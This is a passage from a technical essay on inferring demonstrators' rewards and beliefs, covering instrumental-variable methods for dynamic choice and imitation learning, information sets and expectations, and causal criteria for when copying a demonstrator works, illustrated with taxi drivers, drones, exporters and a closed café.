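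One of their applications concerns taxi drivers in New York. Each hour, a driver who has already worked k hours decides whether to continue or stop for the day. Another hour of driving is worth

θ₀ + θ₁w + θ₂k + ξ,

where w is the earnings a driver can expect in that hour and ξ stands for conditions that all drivers see but the data omit, such as congestion or roadworks. Stopping is worth zero and ends the day's decisions.

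Under the softmax rule, the log odds of continuing equal this payoff plus the discounted value the driver expects from being able to choose again an hour later. That expected value is not in the record, but next hour's choices reveal what it turned out to be. As in the anchor calculation earlier, the value of a decision equals the value of any one action minus the logarithm of that action's probability. Stopping is worth zero, so next hour's decision is worth −log P′(stop), where P′(stop) is the share of drivers with k + 1 hours behind them who stop then. Substituting this gives

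log [P(continue) / P(stop)] + β log P′(stop) = θ₀ + θ₁w + θ₂k + ξ + e,

where e comes from the drivers' forecast error, the gap between the value they expected and the value that materialised.

Suppose 80 per cent of drivers continue this hour and half of those stop in the next. The log odds of continuing are 1.39. The chance to choose again accounts for 0.69 of that, so the hour of driving itself is worth about 0.69 more than stopping. The analyst can compute everything on the left-hand side by counting and estimate the right-hand side with an ordinary linear regression. Economists call such a relation between choices in neighbouring periods an Euler equation. The analyst does not have to solve the drivers' problem or specify how they predict traffic. The same shortcut works for Zurcher's buses, as shown earlier.

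The regression still needs an instrument, since a street festival may both raise earnings and make driving unpleasant. The instrument must be unrelated to both the shared conditions ξ and the forecast error e. If drivers' expectations are right on average given what they know, their forecast errors are unrelated to anything they already knew, so past earnings meet the second requirement. They meet the first only if the hidden conditions when those earnings were made are unrelated to the ones affecting the present choice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that biased beliefs can also invalidate the argument about forecast errors. If a driver always expects too much from a busy week, the errors last as long as the busy week does, and past earnings then help to predict them.

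The method was checked on simulated people deciding whether to buy a durable good whose price rises with its hidden quality. The instrument was a supply cost that affects the price but not the quality. The averages below come from 5,000 simulated datasets, each with 40 markets and 40 periods.

| Method | Value of owning the good | Price coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Adjacent-period regression, no instrument | −8.62 | +0.14 |
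| Adjacent-period regression, cost as instrument | 1.02 | −0.10 |
| Standard method that treats price as the only market condition | 0.26 | −0.01 |

The standard method, which models the future by assuming that buyers look only at price, misses nearly all of their sensitivity to price. When there was no hidden quality, however, its price estimates varied less than half as much as those of the instrument regression, so the instrument regression protects against confounding but is less precise. The test was also easier than real analysis because it supplied the exact choice probabilities, which an analyst would have to estimate from however many people are in each market.

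The taxi study covers 3,937 drivers working day shifts on 209 days in 2013. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the effect of an extra dollar at 0.0036 with no instrument, 0.0067 with earnings one hour earlier as the instrument, and 0.0223 with earnings at the same hour on the previous day. The estimated effect of each hour already worked was −0.291 in all three regressions. Dividing the size of this effect by the effect of a dollar gives the extra earnings drivers must expect in order to make up for each additional hour already worked: $81, $43 and $13 respectively. Average earnings were about $32 an hour.

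Kalouptsidi and colleagues prefer the last figure, $13. Congestion at ten o'clock often began at nine, so earnings an hour earlier are probably related to the same hidden conditions. The previous day's conditions are less likely to be related to them, although roadworks can last for weeks. Earnings at the same hour a week earlier gave a similar but less precise estimate of the effect of a dollar, 0.0198, which reduces the concern about conditions that last only a few days. The true figure is unknown, and the case for $13 rests on the quality of the instrument and on the view that drivers would be unlikely to work at all if fatigue cost them $81.

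The coefficient on hours worked may be biased even though it is stable. The instruments correct for hidden conditions that all drivers share, but stamina differs from driver to driver. Those still on the road after nine hours are disproportionately people who don't tire easily, so the regression would understate how tiring the work is. Changing the earnings instrument would not reveal this bias. Kalouptsidi and colleagues exclude such individual hidden states from their basic model. They suggest first separating the drivers into types with the methods of the previous section and then running a regression for each type.

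Most demonstration data fit this method poorly. It requires many people who face the same hidden conditions at the same moment, and each robot operator usually works alone with a different scene. Thousands of people using one website during the same outage would fit better. But an assistant most needs to know each user's purpose, and the method cannot correct for hidden information that differs from person to person.

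### Gusts of wind and earlier positions

Machine learning researchers have used instruments in much the same way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs are a good instrument because they change ticket prices without changing how much people want to fly. Sets of demonstrations rarely include a comparable variable, so several researchers have looked for an instrument inside the trajectory.

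In 2022 Swamy and colleagues used instruments to handle noise that lasts longer than one step. In their model, as Shao and colleagues describe it, the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus a disturbance, part of which carries over from the previous step. This causes the confounding described earlier for a drone in a long gust.

For example, a pilot might steer a drone along a line and try to correct half of its deviation at every step. Each gust of wind lasts two steps and adds the same amount to the recorded control signal in both. Gusts are independent and normally distributed. When the drone is 4 metres to the right, the pilot intends a correction of 2 metres, but the average recorded correction is only 1 metre, because a gust that helped push the drone there is often still blowing. An imitator trained on the record would correct a quarter of each deviation instead of half.

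The analyst can instead sort the record by where the drone was two steps earlier. If it was 4 metres to the right then, it is now 1.5 metres to the right on average, and the average recorded correction is 0.75 metres. The ratio of correction to displacement is one half, as the pilot intends. This works because the gusts now affecting the controls had not begun two steps ago, so the earlier position is unrelated to them. The earlier position still helps to predict the present one, and the pilot responds only to the present one.

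When gusts last longer, the analyst has to use earlier positions, which are weaker instruments. In this example, the link between past and present positions halves with each step back. The ratio is still correct on average in a very long record, but it is unreliable in a short one because it divides one small, noisy number by another.

### When the expert also sees something

Swamy and colleagues' pilot knows nothing that the imitator does not. Shao and colleagues add facts that the expert sees and the record omits, so that the recorded action becomes

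a = π(x, u) + noise,

where u is what the expert sees and neither expert nor imitator sees the noise. As explained earlier, the imitator should respond to the first and ignore the second. Their solution is a policy that depends on the whole recorded history, because past states and actions contain clues about u. They require that the recorded action and the learned policy's action agree on average, given only the history up to k steps ago. The noise must have died out within k steps, so that earlier history is unrelated to the noise in the present action.

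The algorithm first fits a model that generates the latest k steps of a trajectory from the earlier steps. It then trains a policy on these generated steps, so that differences caused by the current noise average out.

The requirement does not single out the expert's policy if a policy may use the history in any way. For example, a policy could ignore the latest k steps and always take the average action predicted from the older history, which would satisfy the requirement exactly but fly the drone badly. The answer in the drone example was unique because the correction could depend only on the present position. Shao and colleagues' guarantee depends on how far a policy can be from the expert's while nearly meeting the requirement, and that distance has no useful limit if the policies are unrestricted. The result therefore depends on the restrictions of the chosen policy class and the details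 of training, as well as on the instrument.

They tested the algorithm on a simulated airline that sets ticket prices and on three simulated robots (Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper). The airline's expert knew about seasonal demand, and the robots' expert knew a target speed that changed during each run. Neither fact was in the record. Noise also disturbed the states and actions. Each imitator learned from 40 trajectories of 500 steps, and scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the expert without noise got 1.

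Plain copying scored close to a random policy on ticket pricing and learned nothing useful on the robots. Copying with access to the history did no better, because the history helps predict both the noise and the expert's information. Swamy and colleagues' method, adapted to longer noise, removed much of the noise but had to assume an average season or speed. The new algorithm did best throughout, but its advantage in ticket pricing nearly disappeared once the noise lasted 20 steps and the usable history was too old to help much in predicting current demand.

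The user has to tell the algorithm how long the noise lasts. Shao and colleagues examined what happens when the noise lasts ten steps and the user guesses too low.

| Assumed length of noise | Score on Half Cheetah | Score on ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 steps | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 steps | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 steps | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A small mistake in the assumed length does little harm on Half Cheetah, but performance halves between six steps and five. Guessing too high is safer, though it weakens the instrument. Shao and colleagues say that the right length generally cannot be verified from the data, and recommend relying on knowledge of the task, with statistical tests as an indirect check.

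The simulations were built to meet the method's assumptions. The noise was added to the action and disappeared completely after a set number of steps. For the robots, Shao and colleagues also rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed, so that an imitator could work out the hidden speed from past movement. A real operator's private knowledge may not be recoverable in this way. Shao and colleagues consider additive noise reasonable for wind acting on a drone but not for much of healthcare.

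*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) handles similar problems without an instrument. It assumes that the analyst has a diagram of what causes what, and uses the diagram to choose which recorded variables the imitator may look at. In one task, a four-legged robot walks through a maze with a compass that hidden wind disturbs, and the imitator ignores the compass. Across all the tasks, the paper's imitators reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that used every recorded variable failed. This approach works well when the imitator can do without the misleading variable, but a drone's imitator can't ignore the drone's position.

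### Earlier states as instruments for a reward

Earlier states contain information about what the expert still sees, which helps imitation but makes them invalid instruments for inferring a reward. The analyst wants to know how the recorded state affects the choice with hidden information held fixed. An earlier state that is related to lasting hidden information violates independence. It also violates exclusion, because the present state cannot account for all of its connection with the choice.

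Suppose an analyst studying the commuters suspects that yesterday's choice is confounded and uses the choice from two days ago as an instrument for it. People who cycled two days ago are 64 percentage points more likely than others to have cycled yesterday, and also 64 points more likely to cycle today, in both cases because they are more likely to have a shower. The ratio of these two differences is 1, so the analyst concludes that cycling yesterday makes a person certain to cycle today. Cycling yesterday has no effect, so this estimate is 100 points too high, compared with 64 for the naive comparison.

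An earlier state is a good instrument when the hidden information is temporary, like a gust of wind, but a bad one when it lasts, like the demonstrator's type or purpose. Going back further doesn't help, because lasting information affected those earlier states too. Berry and Compiani avoid this problem by using past conditions that the demonstrator did not control, such as market size, instead of the demonstrator's own past behaviour. A teleoperated robot's record offers a few such conditions. For example, a late delivery of parts this morning may have left the workbench in an unusual state for reasons unrelated to the operator's skill or plans.

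A history-dependent policy needs similar caution, because it predicts the expert's actions from the full record but isn't the rule the expert follows. An analyst who put its probabilities into the softmax formula would wrongly infer that the expert cares about the past itself, when the past only helps the imitator guess what the expert knows.

### Randomising tasks and interfaces

People who collect demonstrations can create instruments instead of searching for them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe a study by Diamond, McQuade and Qian that used a 1994 ballot initiative in San Francisco, which brought some families under rent control but not others. Both groups lived in the same neighbourhoods, so subtracting one group's equation from the other's removed the neighbourhoods' hidden attractions. Even with chance assignment, Diamond, McQuade and Qian still needed past states as instruments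 for the forecast errors, and had to assume that any mistaken beliefs were the same on average in both groups.

In demonstrations, assigning tasks to operators at random guarantees that the task is unrelated to their skill or temperament. But the current task fails exclusion, because an operator told to fetch a cup reaches for it on instruction, whatever the state of the table. The analyst should record the current task as part of the state and use the previous task as the instrument. If the previous random task left the arm on the far side of the table, the arm's present position does not depend on the operator's private plans for the new task. The previous task plays the same role as past market size in Berry and Compiani. It would fail as an instrument if it had also tired the operator or taught them something useful for the present task.

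Random assignment also protects only against hidden facts about what it randomizes. If a company sends pairs of AI answers to raters at random, careful raters see the same mix of answers as careless ones, which removes confounding by type of rater. But if long answers tend to be more accurate, and the record contains only length, raters will still seem to like length for its own sake. Separating the two effects would require varying length at random while keeping accuracy the same.

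Software that opened either the spreadsheet or the email program at random at the start of each session would change the state directly, and could show whether the computer users described earlier really dislike leaving a spreadsheet. Switching itself would be deterring them if people with the same mix of purposes tended to stay wherever they started, but not if they moved at once to whichever program their task required.

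A random draw ensures independence, so exclusion is the condition to worry about. Making a button larger also makes it easier to press, which changes the payoff of pressing it. Users may take a preselected option as a recommendation, in which case the interface has changed their beliefs. Opening one program instead of another seems safer, but some people may read even that as a hint about what to do first. Relevance can also fail. If everyone closes the unwanted window within a second, the draw barely affects the screens in the rest of the session.

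Randomised starting conditions and earlier random tasks seem the most credible of these candidates for inferring a reward. Earlier states are available in every dataset, but they suit a narrower problem, the removal of short-lived noise. All of these sources can supply only a limited number of instruments. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' linear regression needs at least as many instruments as unknown payoff coefficients, although a recorded variable unrelated to the hidden information can serve as its own instrument. A taxi study with one suspect variable needs one good instrument. A reward model with millions of parameters, most of them attached to features that a person's purpose might influence, would need far more random variation than any interface experiment is likely to supply. An experimenter could still test a few important conclusions one at a time, such as whether users really dislike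 switching programs.

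## What the demonstrator knew: information sets and beliefs

A good instrument can show how a recorded fact affected a choice when hidden information is held fixed. It can't show what the demonstrator expected to happen next, and the value of an action depends on that expectation. Write b(x′|x,a) for the demonstrator's belief about the next state. The action value is then

Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + β Σ b(x′|x,a) V(x′).

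Earlier formulas had the true transition probability p where this one has b. Economists call the assumption that b equals p "rational expectations". It is weaker than perfect foresight, the assumption that the demonstrator knows what will happen. Someone who expects a fair coin to land heads half the time has rational expectations but no foresight. An analyst who assumes rational expectations still has to specify the demonstrator's information set, meaning everything the demonstrator knew when choosing, because the accurate forecast is different for someone who has seen the coin land.

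### The closed café

Steinhardt and Evans illustrate what happens when the analyst gets the information set wrong with a traveller who sets out for a café that has already closed. Suppose the walk costs 1 unit, a drink is worth D, and the traveller believes the café is open with probability q. Going is worth qD − 1 more than staying at home. If people in this position go 73 per cent of the time, the log odds of going are 1, so qD must be 2. Travellers who were 90 per cent sure the café was open must value a drink at about 2.2.

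An analyst who assumes the demonstrator knew it was closed sets q to zero. No value of D can then explain the trips, and the model fits only if the walk is worth +1 instead of −1. Steinhardt and Evans warn about this inference that the demonstrator likes walking.

Assuming that the demonstrator knows too little distorts the inference just as much. Suppose the neighbours check online, find that the café is closed, and go for a walk only 27 per cent of the time, otherwise staying at home. An analyst who thinks the neighbours believed the café was equally likely to be open or closed solves D/2 − 1 = −1 and concludes that a drink is worth nothing to them.

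Beliefs can be inaccurate even when the information set is right. Suppose the café is open only three days in ten, but everyone still thinks it is open nine in ten. An analyst who estimates the opening rate from the log and assumes rational expectations solves 0.3D = 2 and infers that the drink's value is 6.7, three times its true value.

In that calculation the analyst has to write down 0.3, and might wonder whether the travellers would agree with it. Model-free methods, such as the temporal-difference method described earlier, don't require the analyst to specify a probability, because they average over what actually followed each action. In a long log, the café is open for three arrivals in ten, so the average is 0.3D whatever the travellers believed. Rawat and Rust point out that model-free IRL therefore implicitly makes the strong assumption of rational expectations, which here means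 that the demonstrator's model of the world was correct, and they consider this assumption doubtful.

### Why choices alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards

The travellers' choices reveal only the product qD, not q or D separately. The same problem arises in any sequence of decisions. Putting any beliefs in place of p in the anchor calculation from the first section and solving for V gives a reward that, combined with those beliefs, reproduces the recorded policy exactly. The choices therefore can't rule out any beliefs.

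In the bus study, an anchor action would supply 90 missing numbers, one for each mileage interval. Unrestricted beliefs about next month's mileage would add 16,020 unknowns.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates the argument with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer. One wants only money, and the other maximises the product of the two players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness. Each may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If the sum is $12, their best offers are as follows.

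| Believed chance of acceptance | Offer from a proposer who wants only money | Offer from a fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from one half at $0 to certainty at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, including two who care nothing for the other player. An analyst who knew what proposers expected could tell those who care about the other player from those who don't under the first and third beliefs, but not under the second, because both then make the same offer.

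Economists have usually dealt with the problem by assuming what people expect, and Manski shows how much these assumptions vary in research on education. One study assumed that students expected to earn the average income of an earlier cohort with the same degree. Another assumed that they knew the true relation between ability and lifetime income. If young people ignore their own ability when forecasting their income, an analyst who assumes they use it may wrongly conclude that they don't care how much college would raise their earnings.

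Manski calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that expectations are generally even approximately rational. A teenager trying to learn the returns to education would have to solve problems that labour economists still disagree about, and would have less data. The objection is weaker in Zurcher's case, because he had years of experience with his own buses. The assumption of rational expectations is more credible the more often the demonstrator has faced the decision and the sooner the results became clear.

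### Asking for expectations

Manski's remedy is to ask people how likely they think an outcome is. Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey respondents for the probability that they will lose their job, be a victim of crime or earn a given income. If the traveller reports a 90 per cent chance that the café is open, the analyst has the missing probability and can divide 2 by 0.9.

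This works only if the reported probability is the one that guided the choice. Someone who has never thought about the odds may make up a figure on the spot. Manski suggests letting people give a range when they are unsure, in which case the analyst would also infer a range of rewards. The answers also describe beliefs only under the conditions in which the analyst asked. To predict what travellers would do if the café changed its hours, the analyst would need to know how they would find out and how quickly they would believe it.

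### Later outcomes that predict earlier choices

We can sometimes infer what people knew from how their choices correlate with later events. *Separating Heterogeneity from Uncertainty* (Cunha and Heckman, 2021) gives a simple version of this inference. If people spend according to the income they expect over their lifetime, the correlation between current spending and later income measures how much of that income they foresaw and acted on.

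*Separating uncertainty from heterogeneity in life cycle earnings* (Cunha, Heckman and Navarro, 2005) applies the idea to the decision to go to college. It divides each person's financial return to college into a part η that the person knew when deciding and a part ν that emerged later. Only η can affect the decision. The analyst proposes an information set, uses it to forecast each person's return, and subtracts the forecast from the actual return. If the remainder helps to predict who went to college, the students knew something that the proposed set leaves out.

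Cunha and colleagues show that, even under favourable conditions, an instrument recovers only the average return and its total variability, not how much of that variability students foresaw.

The test as described needs each person's earnings both with and without college, but the analyst can observe only one of the two. Cunha and colleagues address this by assuming that a few hidden factors, such as ability and motivation, account for all the remaining connections between earnings with college, earnings without it, the costs of college and the decision to go. This assumption lets them estimate each factor's influence on the decision and on later earnings. Students knew about a factor if it influences both, whereas if it affects only earnings, they either didn't know about it or didn't use it. Cunha and colleagues estimate that students could forecast about 60 per cent of the variability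 in returns to schooling.

An economist who treated all of that variability as risk would therefore greatly exaggerate students' uncertainty. But the 60 per cent figure depends on assumptions about markets as well as hidden factors. In the 2005 model, people can insure against risk and so choose whichever path has the higher expected wealth. If they can't borrow or insure, a student who foresees high earnings may still be unable to afford college, and the choice won't reveal what the student knew. To deal with this, Navarro adds data on consumption and a model of borrowing limits in *Using Observed Choices to Infer Agent's Information*.

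The test can detect only knowledge that people acted on. A student who knows that college will pay off but would go anyway looks the same as one who goes without knowing. This limitation matters less for inferring a reward, since unused knowledge didn't affect the choices, than for predicting what the student would do if fees tripled.

The idea also applies to demonstrations whose consequences appear later. Suppose doctors take a blood sample and start treatment two days before the laboratory result arrives. If, among patients with identical records, the result helps to predict which drug the doctors chose, they were responding to signs of infection that the records omit. The drug can't have influenced the result, because the doctors took the sample before treatment.

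### What exporters knew

An analyst may be confident that the demonstrator knew certain things without being able to list everything the demonstrator knew. *What Do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2018) develops a method for this situation and uses it to estimate what it costs a Chilean firm to start selling in a foreign country. The data combine customs records with a survey of manufacturers from 1995 to 2005, covering 266 chemical firms with 22 possible destinations and 372 food firms with 34. In the model, a firm exports to a country if its expected profit there exceeds a fixed cost, which depends on distance and a component that only the firm sees.

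Dickstein and Morales estimated the cost under three assumptions about what firms know. Under perfect foresight, firms correctly predict the part of their export revenue that the data can measure. Under minimal information, they know only how far away the country is, how much Chile exported there last year and their own domestic sales last year. Under the weakest assumption, firms know at least these three things. The results for chemicals are below, with 95 per cent confidence ranges in the last row.

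| What firms know | Argentina | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything measurable | $868,000 | $2,621,000 | $1,645,000 |
| Exactly three facts | $349,000 | $1,069,000 | $668,000 |
| At least three facts | $80,000–103,000 | $309,000–414,000 | $181,000–240,000 |

The dollar amounts depend on an assumed sensitivity of demand to price, but the ratios between the rows do not. For the same firms and decisions, the estimated cost of exporting to Argentina is at least eight times higher under perfect foresight than under the weakest assumption about what the firms knew.

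A simplified case shows why. Suppose that in a typical market the profit before the fixed cost is 2 and the cost is 4, so few firms export. Firms foresee only half of any departure from the typical profit, so they respond to a market worth 2 more as if it were worth 1 more. An analyst who assumes they foresaw all of it concludes that firms respond only half as strongly to profit as they really do. With that weaker response, the analyst needs a gap between profit and cost of about 4, rather than 2, to explain why so few firms export, and so estimates the cost at about 6 rather than 4. The analyst thinks the cost kept firms out of good markets, when in fact they didn't know those markets were good.

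The weakest assumption leads to inequalities instead of a single estimate. The reasoning is easiest to follow with the softmax rule. Let e be a firm's expected profit before the fixed cost c. Then

P(export) = P(stay out) · exp(e − c).

The analyst doesn't know e, but has the actual profit y, which equals e plus a forecast error. If expectations are rational, the errors average zero whatever the firm knew. The exponential curves upwards, so replacing e with y can only raise the average of the right-hand side:

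share exporting ≤ average of exp(y − c), counting firms that export as zero.

The right-hand side falls as c rises, so this puts a ceiling on the cost. Swapping the roles of exporting and staying out gives a floor. Suppose the profit y is equally likely to be 3 or 1, and the true cost is 2. If firms can't predict the profit, half of them export whether it is high or low, and the bounds are 1.57 and 2.43. If they can, 73 per cent export when it is high and 27 per cent when it is low, and both bounds are exactly 2. The bounds contain the true cost in both cases, and the analyst does not have to decide whether firms could predict the profit.

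Dickstein and Morales use a normal distribution for the private component. They add a second set of inequalities, based on the reasoning that a firm that chose to export must have expected to gain from it. They apply all the inequalities separately to groups of firms defined by the three known facts, which narrows the range.

The same inequalities can test what firms knew. If the analyst adds a fact to the known minimum and no cost satisfies all the inequalities, either the firms did not know that fact or the model is wrong in some other way. Dickstein and Morales changed only the facts that firms were assumed to know. The data were consistent with firms knowing the three basic facts and inconsistent with perfect foresight. They then added the previous year's conditions in each country, as reflected in Chilean firms' export revenue there. The data were consistent with large firms knowing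 these conditions, even large firms that had not exported the year before, but most tests rejected the hypothesis that small firms knew them. Failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it, but the contrast between large and small firms is harder to explain by a general fault in the model.

What would help firms depends on whether they lack knowledge or face high costs. In a simulation of chemical firms that start with only the three facts, telling them last year's conditions reduces the number of firm–country pairs with exports by 3.5 to 5.7 per cent but raises total export revenue by 6.4 to 9.5 per cent. Firms withdraw from markets where they would have lost money and enter better ones. An analyst who assumed that firms already had perfect foresight would predict no benefit from giving them this information.

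The method still requires strong assumptions. It allows for ignorance but not for bias, since a firm that is always too optimistic has forecast errors that don't average to zero. The private component of cost must be unrelated to what the firm knows about revenue, and the main model leaves out lasting hidden differences between firms. The analyst also needs a measured payoff, here revenue in dollars, to compare with the unknown cost, and many demonstrations don't have one.

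### Bounds that hold for any information

Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, don't require even a known minimum of information. In their model, people start with the same prior beliefs and may receive any signal about their options, and the signals can be entirely different for different people. Each person then updates by Bayes's rule and chooses the option that looks best.

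The analyst can't check every possible signal, but can instead consider an adviser who knows everything and tells each person what to do. People follow the advice only if, given that they received it, the recommended action is best for them. Bergemann and Morris proved that the choice patterns such an adviser could produce are exactly those that some set of signals could produce. For each candidate reward, the analyst can then use linear programming to check whether the recorded choices are among them.

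The café is a small example, if we leave out private shocks. A traveller goes on half of all days. The café is open on 40 per cent of the days when the traveller goes and on 20 per cent of the others. Whatever the traveller knew, going must have been worth its cost on average on the days the traveller went, so 0.4D ≥ 1. On the other days, going must have looked no better than staying, so 0.2D ≤ 1. The value of the drink, D, is therefore between 2.5 and 5. If the log showed only that the café opened on 30 per cent of days, and not which days, the analyst could conclude only that D is at least 1.67.

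Gualdani and Sinha applied their method to a survey of voters in the 2017 British general election. They assumed that voters knew how close each party was to them on a few prominent issues, but might be uncertain about the candidates and about more technical policies. Several conclusions about what voters want held if voters were assumed to know everything about these other matters, or nothing, but were no longer clear-cut when the analysis left open how much they knew. Much of the apparent evidence about voters' preferences therefore came from the assumption about what they knew.

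These bounds reflect what an analyst can't know, but they can be too wide to guide a decision. They also rely on people interpreting their signals correctly, so they would not hold for the travellers who think a café is open nine days in ten when it is open only three.

### Known rewards, chosen attention and joint inference

An analyst who knows the reward can instead infer the demonstrator's beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong, in which a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The player's choices of serve direction show how likely they think each direction is to lead to a win, provided their beliefs follow a reasonably simple form. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the players serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted.

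This is a problem for the assumption of rational expectations, since professionals have hit thousands of serves and learn the result within seconds. If their beliefs are still wrong, long experience is not enough to justify the assumption. But the conclusion depends on players wanting only to win the game. A player who also wanted to protect a sore shoulder, or who knew of an opponent's injury, would appear to have false beliefs.

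Beliefs can also be incomplete because the demonstrator decided that finding out wasn't worth the trouble. Economists call this rational inattention. In Matejka and McKay's model of a single choice, mentioned earlier, people pay a cost λ per unit of information, and their choice probabilities are

π(a|x) = P(a) exp(r(x,a)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(r(x,b)/λ), summed over all actions b.

P(a) is how often the person takes action a overall, and it weights each action regardless of the case at hand. For example, a clerk who reads each form only briefly may approve 90 per cent of them because most are sound. This weighting adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log odds of approval for every form, including the faulty ones. An analyst who fits the ordinary softmax rule infers that the clerk enjoys approving forms. If most of the forms became faulty, an attentive clerk would stop favouring approval by default,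 but the analyst's model would keep predicting approvals.

Rawat and Rust report that Hoiles and colleagues built this idea into IRL in 2020 and applied it to comments on YouTube. In the model, a person first chooses how closely to attend and then acts on what they noticed. The method recovers both the reward and the cost of attention. It assumes that people allocate attention optimally, which requires them to know roughly what they are missing. A clerk who doesn't know that faulty forms are common may read too little, and the method would attribute this to a high cost of reading.

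Cognitive scientists have gone further and inferred beliefs and rewards together. In the Bayesian theory of mind of Baker and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust also summarise, an observer assumes that a person plans sensibly on the basis of beliefs that may be false, and looks for combinations of beliefs and desires that make the behaviour likely. In the café example, the trips alone cannot separate q from D. After a single trip, every pair with qD = 2 fits equally well, so the observer's prior decides between them. Thousands more trips would only make the estimate of qD more precise.

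An observer can distinguish a mistaken belief from a preference by watching what someone does after learning the truth. Suppose a traveller walks to a café and finds the door locked. If they head for another café, they wanted a drink and had thought this one was open. If they stroll on through the park, the walk may have been the point. This inference works because the observer knows when the traveller could first see the door and assumes that they drew the obvious conclusion. It can fail when people forget things. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords. Standard models of planning with limited information don't explain why people forget some strings of characters and not others, so an algorithm might infer that the person likes resetting passwords.

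### What a designer of demonstrations can record

Unlike economists working from old records, someone who collects demonstrations can measure or control what the demonstrator sees. The simplest approach is to control it, for example by having a robot's operator work only from the robot's own camera feed. The record then contains nearly everything the operator can see of the scene. It doesn't show the operator's beliefs about how objects behave, such as whether a box is heavy.

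A screen recording shows what information was available to a computer user, apart from phone calls, paper notes and memory. But an analyst who assumes the user knew everything on the screen would repeat the mistake of the closed café. Gaze tracking helps narrow down what the user saw. If they never looked at a warning, it probably played no part in their decision, unless they remembered it from before. But they may have looked at a warning without understanding it, so gaze is better evidence of what a person missed than of what they understood.

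Facts that a user read and then repeated correctly could serve as the known minimum in Dickstein and Morales's method. To use their inequalities, the designer would also need a measured payoff, such as minutes saved or money earned, and forecast errors that average zero. A booking task with real prices might qualify, but editing an essay would not.

Asking users what they believe takes less effort and applies more widely. The question should come before the outcome, because a reason given afterwards may be one the user worked out later. It should also ask for a probability instead of a general explanation. The answer to "How likely is it that the figure is in this email?" gives the analyst a number to put in place of b. Asking about every step would be tiresome and might make people think harder than usual, so it would be better to interrupt at a few random steps and check whether the interruptions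 change what people do next.

Designers could also borrow from the tennis study by including some tasks with a stated reward, such as a cash prize for finding a file quickly. Choices in those tasks would show how accurate the users' beliefs about the software are. The analyst could then apply the estimated beliefs to tasks where the reward is unknown, assuming that people form beliefs the same way when no prize is at stake.

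No single recording covers every case. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a person takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. They may wrongly believe that it works, want its side effects, or have picked up the wrong pill. Asking what they expect the drug to do would separate the first two explanations. Someone who had picked up the wrong pill would answer about the drug they meant to take, so the analyst would also need a picture of the bottle.

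## Copying the demonstrator, recovering the reward and acting in new conditions

Some of what demonstrators know stays hidden, however carefully a designer records what they see. How much this matters depends on the analyst's aim, which may be to get a machine to perform as well as the demonstrator, to learn the demonstrator's reward, or to predict what people would do or decide what a machine should do in new conditions.

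Suppose some drivers accelerate harder when loud music is playing. A camera above the road can't detect the music, and the music affects safety only through the acceleration. A machine that accelerates hard as often as the drivers do in the same traffic will be exactly as safe as they are. But an analyst who infers a reward from the footage will underestimate how much drivers care about everything the camera records, because of the averaging described earlier. If someone banned car radios, the copied policy would also no longer predict how people drive.

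### A tail light that the camera misses

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) starts with drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not their tail lights, which drivers use to see that the car ahead is slowing down.

In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects. Let x be the recorded traffic, u the tail light, a the driver's acceleration and y the quality of the drive, which nobody measures. Arrows run from x, u and a to y because the quality of the drive depends on all three, and from x and u to a because the driver responds to both.

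*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* simplifies the case by leaving out x. The car ahead slows down half the time. The driver accelerates when it isn't slowing and holds back when it is, so the distance between the cars is always right, which earns 1 point. A machine that copies how often the driver accelerates will accelerate at random half the time and earn half a point on average.

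Zhang and colleagues give a criterion for when copying will work. They remove the arrows that leave the action in the causal diagram. Any route that still connects the action to the outcome, such as a ← u → y, reflects a shared cause instead of the action's own effect. Copying works if the machine can observe a set of recorded variables that blocks all these routes. The machine should then choose each action as often as the demonstrator did when those variables had the same values.

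Holding a common cause or an intermediate step fixed blocks a route through it. If two arrows on a route point into the same variable, the route is already blocked. Holding that variable fixed opens the route, so an imitator can do worse by using more of the record.

In the motorway case, nothing in the footage blocks the route through the tail light. If there were no arrow from u to y, as with the loud music, the recorded traffic would be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the criterion is necessary and sufficient. If no suitable set of variables exists, there is at least one possible world with the same arrows in which the machine can't match the demonstrator. Even then, the probabilities in a particular record may make imitation possible, and Zhang and colleagues give a method for checking.

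Losing half the reward is close to a worst case. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports a test with two actions in sequence, using 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. The average gap between the machine's performance and the expert's was at most 0.27 per cent with badly chosen inputs, and about 0.04 per cent with inputs chosen using the criterion. Few random models contain a hidden variable as decisive as a tail light. In one diagram, the machine could not copy the first action properly, but this did no harm because the second action could make up for it.

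### Matching a performance that nobody can measure

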